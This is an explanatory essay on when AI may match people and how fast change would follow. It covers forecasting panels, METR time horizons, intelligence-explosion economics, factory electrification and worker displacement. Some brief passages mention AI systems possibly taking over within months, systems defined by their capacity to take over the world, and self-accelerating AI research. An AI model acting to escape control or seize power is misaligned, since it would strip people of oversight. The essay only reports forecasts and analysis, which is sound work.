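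Ajeya Cotra tried to repair the method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). TAI, or transformative AI, meant a system able to change the world economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used several biological yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, rather than to run one. One brain growing to adulthood performs around 10^24 operations, and all the brains in the evolutionary line that led to us performed around 10^41. Other yardsticks, based on the size of neural networks and of the genome, fell in between. She gave each a weight, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how far algorithms would improve and how much developers would spend, to estimate when they could afford the training. Her median was about 2050, which she moved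 up to about 2040 two years later.

Developers passed the lowest yardstick, a childhood's worth of computation, in 2022, and by 2025 the largest training runs used more than a hundred times as much. Machines still did not match people, so that amount was not enough with the methods of the time. The highest yardstick remains far out of reach. Because the two are seventeen powers of ten apart, the forecast date depends mainly on the weights Cotra chose to give the yardsticks, which were a matter of judgement. Her report made the assumptions easy to see and dispute, but she could not derive a date from biology alone.

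### Panels and prediction sites

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey round that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's standing panel consists of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. The median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

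These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The median date under that assumption is 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only after that. To count as AGI, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a higher standard of performance than matching people, but it excludes manual work.

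The panel was also forecasting its own future opinion, since AGI counts as having arrived once most panelists agree that it has. The institute had earlier misreported a similar question. It reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Readers objected, and the institute changed its wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

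Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, gives earlier dates for more narrowly defined events. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general AI" at August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" at October 2032. The weakly general system has to pass a typed conversation test, two academic tests and a test on an old video game. The general system has to hold up under two hours of hostile questioning, answer expert examination questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions. These tests make it easier to agree on whether the event has happened, but like Turing's test they leave out cost. The forecasters are also volunteers, many of whom presumably follow the subject because they expect a lot from it.

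### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures something closer to real work. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. By METR's figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later updates, the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. A correction that same month lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

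METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months over the whole series from 2019. Several later estimates are about four months. A full working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, models would reach a working year in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in mid-2028 if it doubles every four months, and in the spring of 2030 if it doubles every seven. Using a working month as the threshold would move the mid-2028 date only about fourteen months earlier, so the exact threshold matters less than whether the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate.

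METR itself warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because too few of its present tasks are that long. Any extrapolation now has to build on that part of the curve. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, where success is easy to check. And a 50% horizon means that the model fails at half the tasks of that length, a failure rate that would soon get an employee dismissed, even one on low wages.

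The chart also covers only the models that companies let outsiders test. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) reports that 17 of 25 researchers interviewed expected companies and governments to keep more of the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they do, machines will match people before the public record shows it.

Several forecasters build on this trend without taking it literally. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks today's systems are already clever enough in one sense, but that confusion, made-up facts and a poor grasp of their own situation hold them back. He takes the task-length trend as a sign that these faults are shrinking. AGI could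 come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, or later if computing runs short around 2028 or systems can't learn continuously on the job.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, works from the same trend and in April 2026 put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Not all its members have expected the earliest dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, had a median forecast of about 2031 at the time of a survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In that survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the year's AI progress only slightly better than people who expected them by then, and the difference could be due to chance. These one-year results therefore give little reason to trust one group over the other about 2040.

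The philosopher Toby Ord expects less from the trend than Alexander does, but his forecast is not far from Alexander's. In July 2026, he told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He meant systems that were capable of taking over the world and had at least doubled the pace of science and technology. He could not rule out the nine-month timeline he associated with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures, or a date after 2040.

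| Forecast | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a long conversation test, expert exams and programming tests, and assemble a model car | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord, to Wiblin | Take over the world if they chose, and double the pace of science | 2038 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
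| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Adamczewski, 2023 answers merged | Every task or every occupation | 2073 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Hanson's tally, constant pace | Reach human level in the median subfield | 2392 |

Definitions explain only some of the order in this table. The institute's experts gave a later date for desk work alone than AI Impacts' researchers gave for all tasks, including manual ones, though excluding manual work should have made the date earlier. The institute's higher bar for quality may account for some of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from who answered and how each panel read its question.

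### What is left of the case for a distant date

Recent results are the strongest evidence against the constant-pace argument. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote one-sentence summaries of short videos. Human judges rated 27% of the sentences true and 8% relevant to the video. By Cardie's estimate, language processing had eighty years to go. Fourteen years after that conference, commercial models routinely describe videos and hold long conversations. Anyone who extrapolates from the pace of 1992 to 2012 has to treat the progress since then as an exception.

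AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than the surveyed researchers expected. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top journals. By July 2026 an AI system had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Ord, in the conversation with Wiblin, called this impressive because the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. But he had not seen a machine choose which questions deserve an answer or invent new theories in which to ask them, as mathematicians also do.

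Manual work is the best reason to expect a late date for full parity. Respondents in 2023 estimated 17 years until a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and Dollar's figure of "less than 1%" for grasping is among the lowest Hanson collected, although Dollar did see acceleration. None of the rapid trends measures this kind of work. METR's tasks are done on a computer, Alexander's definition covers only knowledge work, and the one physical item in the Metaculus test is a model car. Someone could therefore accept all the short forecasts and still expect electricians to be hard to replace in 2050.

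The argument from unreliability is weaker than it was a few years ago, but it still has some force. Ord expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model, along with others that only a specialist would notice. He suspects that models have become better at avoiding mistakes people can catch, without necessarily being right more often. But the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, was also doubling roughly every four months. Reliability is therefore improving on tasks with a clear right answer. However, a surgeon or an air traffic controller has to succeed far more often than 80% of the time, and the trend at 80% is weak evidence of how long it will take to remove the last few failures.

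Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, has a more basic objection. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026. He argues that systems trained mainly to predict text do not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan actions in it as an animal can. Success in mathematics and programming doesn't refute this, because both consist of symbols, which text-trained systems handle well. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers agreed that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought present methods sufficient. Needing a breakthrough makes the date harder to predict, whether early or late, but doesn't imply that AGI is centuries away.

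Ord gives another reason for delay, which would hold even if LeCun were wrong. He argues that a superintelligent system fresh from training would be the best entry-level candidate for any job, but would lack knowledge of a company's culture, the trust of colleagues and experience of a business cycle. Pooling the experience of many copies would help, but they still couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet. He guesses that reaching senior-level competence could take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Adding 20 years to his median forecast of 2038 would put parity in the slowest jobs in the late 2050s.

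## What speeds up and what slows down the change after machines match people

The pace of change after machines match people depends on how fast researchers build better machines and how fast everyone else puts them to work. Research could accelerate sharply if machines take it over. Judging by past technologies, adoption takes decades. Forecasts range from a few months to most of a century, depending largely on whether forecasters expect research or adoption to set the pace.

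### Good's argument and the threshold it needs

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the accelerating loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one. There would then, he wrote, "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

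That conclusion needs a further assumption, because a cleverer designer may still make slower progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a condition that AI companies could measure.

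They start from an equation for innovation in general, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train an equally capable model. A higher *A* affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse, and it makes AI systems more capable, so they contribute more to research. The total elasticity, *ε*, combines both effects. It is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when *A* is 1% higher, while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay the same. If *ε* is constant, and *A* equals 1 at the start,

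d*A*/d*t* = *g* · *A*^*ε*,

where *g* is the initial growth rate. The threshold is *ε* = 1. Below it, growth slows as *A* rises, and above it growth accelerates without any extra people or computers. The table shows how long successive tenfold gains in efficiency would take if *A* were tripling every year at the start.

| | *ε* = 0.8 | *ε* = 1 | *ε* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenfold gain | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
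| Second | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| Third | 6.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |

When *ε* is 0.8, each tenfold gain takes 58% longer than the one before. When it is 1.2, each takes 37% less time, and an infinite series of gains would fit into about four and a half years. No real process would continue that way forever, because *ε* would fall as researchers ran short of something else. But a few years above the threshold could take machines far past human ability.

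*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold for accelerating progress as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When it exceeds 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. A laboratory with many human researchers could cross this threshold if its machines helped them enough. Full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because progress would still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. Crossing the threshold need not coincide with any particular level of capability and could happen before anyone noticed the acceleration.

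### How fast a gradual takeoff would be

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He argued that somewhat weaker AI would raise growth enormously before any AI was powerful enough to double output in a year, and that the gap between the two would probably last years. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

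Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. The "gradual" outcome in this test would therefore be much faster than any growth the world as a whole has experienced, and very different from the change Hillis described to Joy.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can also develop smoothly and still fail the test. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output rises by 7% in the first year, 22% in the second and 79% in the third. The first one-year doubling would begin early in the third year, before output had doubled over any four-year period. The AI sector would have grown at the same rate throughout, but at first it would have been too small to noticeably affect the total.

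Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model follows AI capability instead. It tracks the computing power available to train the largest AI system, adjusted for better algorithms. Developers increase this by spending more, buying better chips and improving their methods. As it grows, AI can do a larger share of jobs, including chip design and AI research, which speeds up further growth. Astral Codex Ten's *davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the central estimate as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Both figures describe how fast AI's abilities grow, so actually replacing people could take much longer.

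### How strong the loop is now

To estimate where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote their condition as three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is 6.5, because each 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, on a scale where one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The third is how much research effort a more capable AI adds, which nobody has measured well. It must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more effective research for every point on the index.

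They then compared this with what engineers report. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Claude models have since gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast. That works out to a gain of 9% per point, which would give the loop a little under 60% of the strength it needs. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR (2026) note, two of them add that none of the evidence for a bottleneck is overwhelming.

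In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself and would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. Part of the gap may come from how much one trusts what the engineers say. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean that the 16 points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, which is about the lower end of the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

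Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, bases much of his case on OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was around 15 minutes and showed little sign of improving over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, the comparable figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but such a wide gap suggests that ordinary research includes a lot of work the benchmark leaves out.

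Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only general direction, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Naam reads the company's chart as showing that AI took part in over 90% of the work but completed none of it entirely alone.

Naam also saw no acceleration in overall AI progress. Two months later, METR found an acceleration after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic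 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The faster trend depends on models that Anthropic has not released and Naam could not see. Anthropic's published estimate, which left out some of those models, was about 1.7 times.

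Outsiders cannot check METR's result properly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying that details of what drives the speedup would give others "a roadmap". METR gave its overall estimate a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast.

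Even if the doubling is real, it does not show that the loop has crossed the threshold. A weak loop still multiplies the progress that comes from outside it, because each improvement leads to a smaller one, which leads to a smaller one again. Call the product of the three numbers *G*. If *G* is below 1 and the supply of researchers and computing keeps growing steadily, the model implies that progress eventually runs at

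1/(1 − *G*)

times the rate it would have without the loop. A *G* of 0.5 doubles the rate. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to a *G* between 0.23 and 0.67, if the loop accounts for the whole acceleration and has had time to take full effect. But a loop that had already crossed the threshold would also pass through a doubling on its way up, so one year's data cannot separate the two cases. A few more years at twice the old pace would point to a loop below the threshold, whereas a second doubling would be hard to explain that way.

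The news quickly changed some forecasts. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He has called for a pause.

### What could stall the loop

A loop can cross the threshold and then stall. Suppose training a model needs two processes, each using half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can at most double, however good AI gets at that process, because the other process still needs as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making existing programs run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples.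 If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first, then depends again on people with ladders to pick the rest.

Computing may be a tighter limit. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work besides final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers would mostly wait for experiments to finish. Some algorithmic improvements also help only very large models, so their benefits don't appear until someone builds hardware big enough for those models. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each step of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

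On the other hand, copying could greatly expand the research workforce. InfoCom reports that Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. But they think hardware limits or diminishing returns could prevent explosive progress. METR saw no sign in Anthropic's data of a serious obstacle over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion.

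The loop could also accelerate without changing much outside the laboratory, because it requires AI to get better only at AI research. A system might improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and algorithm design while making ordinary progress at managing a building site or calming a frightened patient, because the last two skills depend on data that algorithm research does not produce. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

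### Forty years of electric motors

The best-known evidence for slow adoption comes from the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David studied it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and passed half only around 1920. At that pace, the replacement time for steam and water power was about 30 years, close to the tractor's.

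A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the machines near the engine, and the buildings had to be strong enough to hold the shafts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it had been.

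The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping a whole row. But that required a new factory, and it made no sense to demolish an old one that still had years of use left. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design for the new system. Productivity growth in American manufacturing picked up strongly only in the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations. David estimated statistically that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration.

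*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, examines the same kind of delay on a much larger scale. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first used a technology, while falling further behind in how widely they used it. Early first use is therefore weak evidence of how soon a technology will reach most of the people who could benefit.

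These lags are measured from invention to adoption, and much of that time was spent making the technology good enough to be worth adopting. Machines that match people would already be past that stage. The relevant part of David's story therefore begins when the unit motor was worth buying but factories still had to be rebuilt.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount.

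An example from medicine shows why adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's suspicion of sepsis instead of the disease. Hospitals that have seen such failures will want long trials before they trust the next tool, however capable it is.

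Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does. This argument is weaker once machines match people, because supervision is also work, and a machine that could do nearly all human work could do most of the supervising. Their case for keeping people in these roles then depends on law and on a wish to stay in control, which may be good reasons but are not technical limits.

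### The slowest task

Economists have a more exact account of why automating most of a job can achieve so little. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Machines and people can substitute for each other perfectly within any one task, but no amount of one task makes up for a shortage of another. With *Y*₁ to *Y*ₙ as the amounts of each task, total output is

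*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)),

where *σ*, now measuring how easily one task can stand in for another, is less than 1. If *σ* is 0.5 and there are ten tasks, this reduces to

*Y* = 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + … + 1/*Y*₁₀).

The example starts with 10 units of each of ten tasks, which gives an output of 1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and get steadily better at them, while people keep producing 10 units of the tenth.

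| Units of each automated task | Total output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

The first tenfold improvement in the machines raises output more than fivefold, but the next less than doubles it. Further improvements cannot lift output above 10, because people still make only 10 units of the remaining task. By the same formula, an economy in which software makes up 2% of output would gain only about 2% from unlimited software.

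In practice, workers whose tasks had gone to machines would move to the tenth task. If all ten groups of workers did that task, the ceiling would rise to 100, and growth beyond that would depend on how fast people improved.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of the model to American data since 1950. In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. The measurements are less reliable than the equations, because they estimated which tasks firms had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic.

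Critics accept the idea of weak links more readily than the projected dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in the fastest scenario, and expects machines to take over the remaining tasks sooner, which would raise growth to at least 30%.

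The formula supports the critics more than it first appears to. Output can rise as much as tenfold when 90% of tasks are automated. At 98%, it can rise as much as fiftyfold, even if no worker changes task. Weak links are therefore a strong reason to expect a slow approach to parity, but they would do much less to slow an economy that had nearly reached it.

### What firms and programmers have done so far

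The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% were using it to produce goods or services. On a later, broader question, the share rose from 18% to 22% within eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026). If use kept growing at that rate along the logistic curve of earlier substitutions, it would go from 10% to 90% of firms in about 12 years. Rounding in the 18% and 22% figures alone could put the answer anywhere from about 9 to 16 years.

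That would be quicker than the tractor or the electric motor, but the figure counts firms, so a company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts as much as one that has handed half its work to machines. Counting farms that owned a tractor has the same defect. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it played a part in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Effects on output are even harder to find. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

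Programmers are the most useful group to study, since AI tools suit their work best and are easiest for them to adopt. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's systems. The developers' misjudgment is still relevant, because much of the evidence on AI research consists of engineers estimating their own speed.

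More recently, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write entire files. Each engineer there merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR treats the staff estimates as very weak evidence,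 so part of this gap may come from overestimation. Some of the rest is probably due to the laboratory's own tenth task.

### Could capable machines remove the brakes?

Slow adoption today may not predict slow adoption once machines match people. Factory owners needed decades to adapt because people had to invent new layouts and train engineers, and a machine that matched people could do both. Firms might not even have to reorganise around such a machine, as they do with weaker tools. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would eventually be able to hire AI as a "drop-in remote worker", which takes instructions and uses software as a new colleague would.

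Aschenbrenner also concluded that slow adoption could make the change more abrupt. If reorganising around today's tools takes years, many firms will still not have done it when machines that can do a worker's whole job arrive, and those firms would then skip the intermediate stage. The low figures in the executive survey are as consistent with this as with a gradual spread over decades.

New firms could also avoid the delays of old ones. In the 1910s, a company building a new factory could install a separate electric motor on each machine at once, while an established competitor waited for its old equipment to wear out. A firm that consists mostly of software needs little physical equipment, so new firms could appear faster and in greater numbers.

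Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human behaviour and institutions set the pace of adoption, and that better technology doesn't change them. Their argument is strongest where a step can't be rushed. A trial that measures whether cancer patients are alive after five years takes five years, even if a machine designed the drug in an afternoon. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, and machines cannot help much with construction until there are enough capable robots. It is also hard to see how intelligence alone would remove a legal requirement that a licensed person sign a prescription or a structural plan.

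Local opposition is already slowing the supply of computing. At least 20 American data centre projects collapsed in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, and projects abandoned over three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI progress depends on more computing, this opposition slows the research loop as well as adoption.

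The answer is less convincing for ordinary office work, which needs no clinical trials and mostly no licence. A firm that refuses cheaper labour also has to compete with firms that accept it. Laws can change too. A government that saw a rival country growing at 15% a year would have a strong reason to relax its rules, while one facing mass dismissals might tighten them. So these obstacles would probably delay replacement for decades in some occupations and for only a few years in others, depending more on the law and on whether the work is physical than on how difficult it is.

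Slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate harm. A hospital that is cautious about AI may get a useful diagnostic tool later, but an attacker can still use the same AI to break into its computers. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking a single link can disable the whole chain. An economy could therefore be exposed to the most dangerous things machines can do decades before they replace most of its workers.

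## What the speed of replacement does to workers of different ages

Employers can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone by not replacing workers who retire. This process, called attrition, is the main reason to expect that people could absorb a slow replacement. When machines take over the work faster than people retire, workers who were already in the occupation when the takeover began lose their jobs in mid-career.

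### Retirement against replacement

Suppose that careers last 40 years, that an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage of a career, and that employers stop hiring on the day machines begin to take over. Jobs then disappear at a steady rate until none are left after *T* years. In that time *T*/40 of the incumbents reach retirement, so the share who lose their jobs before retiring is at least

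1 − *T*/40.

The result is 75% for a replacement lasting 10 years, 50% for 20 years, and zero for 40 years or more. If the jobs took 3,000 years to disappear, 75 people would retire in the first year for every job that machines took, and employers would have to keep hiring almost as before.

The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that employers dismiss the people furthest from retirement and keep everyone who can retire before the work runs out. If they dismiss people of all ages equally, some workers lose jobs they could have held to the end, and the share rises to

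((40 − *T*)/*T*) · ln(40/(40 − *T*)).

| Years until the jobs are gone | Incumbents displaced, at least | Displaced if dismissals fall equally on all ages | Average working years lost per incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 93% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 86% | 15 |
| 20 | 50% | 69% | 10 |
| 30 | 25% | 46% | 5 |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last column is the same no matter which workers employers dismiss, because the average incumbent has 20 working years left when the takeover begins and the shrinking occupation provides only *T*/2 years of work per incumbent. Dismissing the young first concentrates the loss on fewer people, who lose an average of 20 years each.

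A steady decline over 40 years takes 32 years to go from 10% to 90% complete, the same as the tractor's replacement time. But most substitutions follow an S-shaped curve. To keep job losses from exceeding one fortieth a year even at the midpoint, *s* can be no higher than 0.1, which makes the replacement time about 44 years. Most of the past innovations that Manuelli and Seshadri list spread faster than that, too fast for retirement alone to absorb the lost jobs.

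Real occupations don't match these assumptions exactly. People also leave jobs because they find better ones, fall ill or have children, so attrition is usually faster than one fortieth a year. It is slower in a young occupation, where few people are close to retirement. The most important assumption is that young people who would have entered the occupation find other work. When *T* is 40, no incumbent has to leave early, but forty years of school-leavers have to find work elsewhere. They can do that easily if only one occupation among hundreds is shrinking. If machines were taking over every occupation at once, and every employer protected its existing staff by hiring nobody, then after ten years a quarter of the people of working age would never have had a job.

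### Moving across or waiting for the next generation

Displaced workers do better when other occupations can use the skills they already have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) studies how much this matters for the speed of adjustment. The paper calls the obstacle skill specificity, meaning how far the skills of one kind of work differ from those used in the rest of the economy. It uses an overlapping-generations model, in which people of many ages work side by side while the old leave and the young enter.

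The model has two kinds of work, and a new technology makes one of them more productive. People choose their skills once, when they start work, by looking ahead to what each kind of work will pay. They can switch later, but they take their old skills with them. Near equilibrium the model reduces to two equations in percentage changes:

demand: *x* = (*θ* − 1) · *A* − *θ* · *w*

supply from one generation: *x* = *η* · *w* + *ψ* · *q*

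Here *A* is the gain in productivity, *x* is employment in the improved work relative to the rest, and *w* is its relative wage. The quantity *q* is the value, when a generation starts work, of the relative wages it can expect from then on. *θ* measures how strongly employers' demand responds to the wage. *η* measures how strongly people already at work respond, and is low when their skills are specific. *ψ* measures how strongly entrants adjust the skills they learn.

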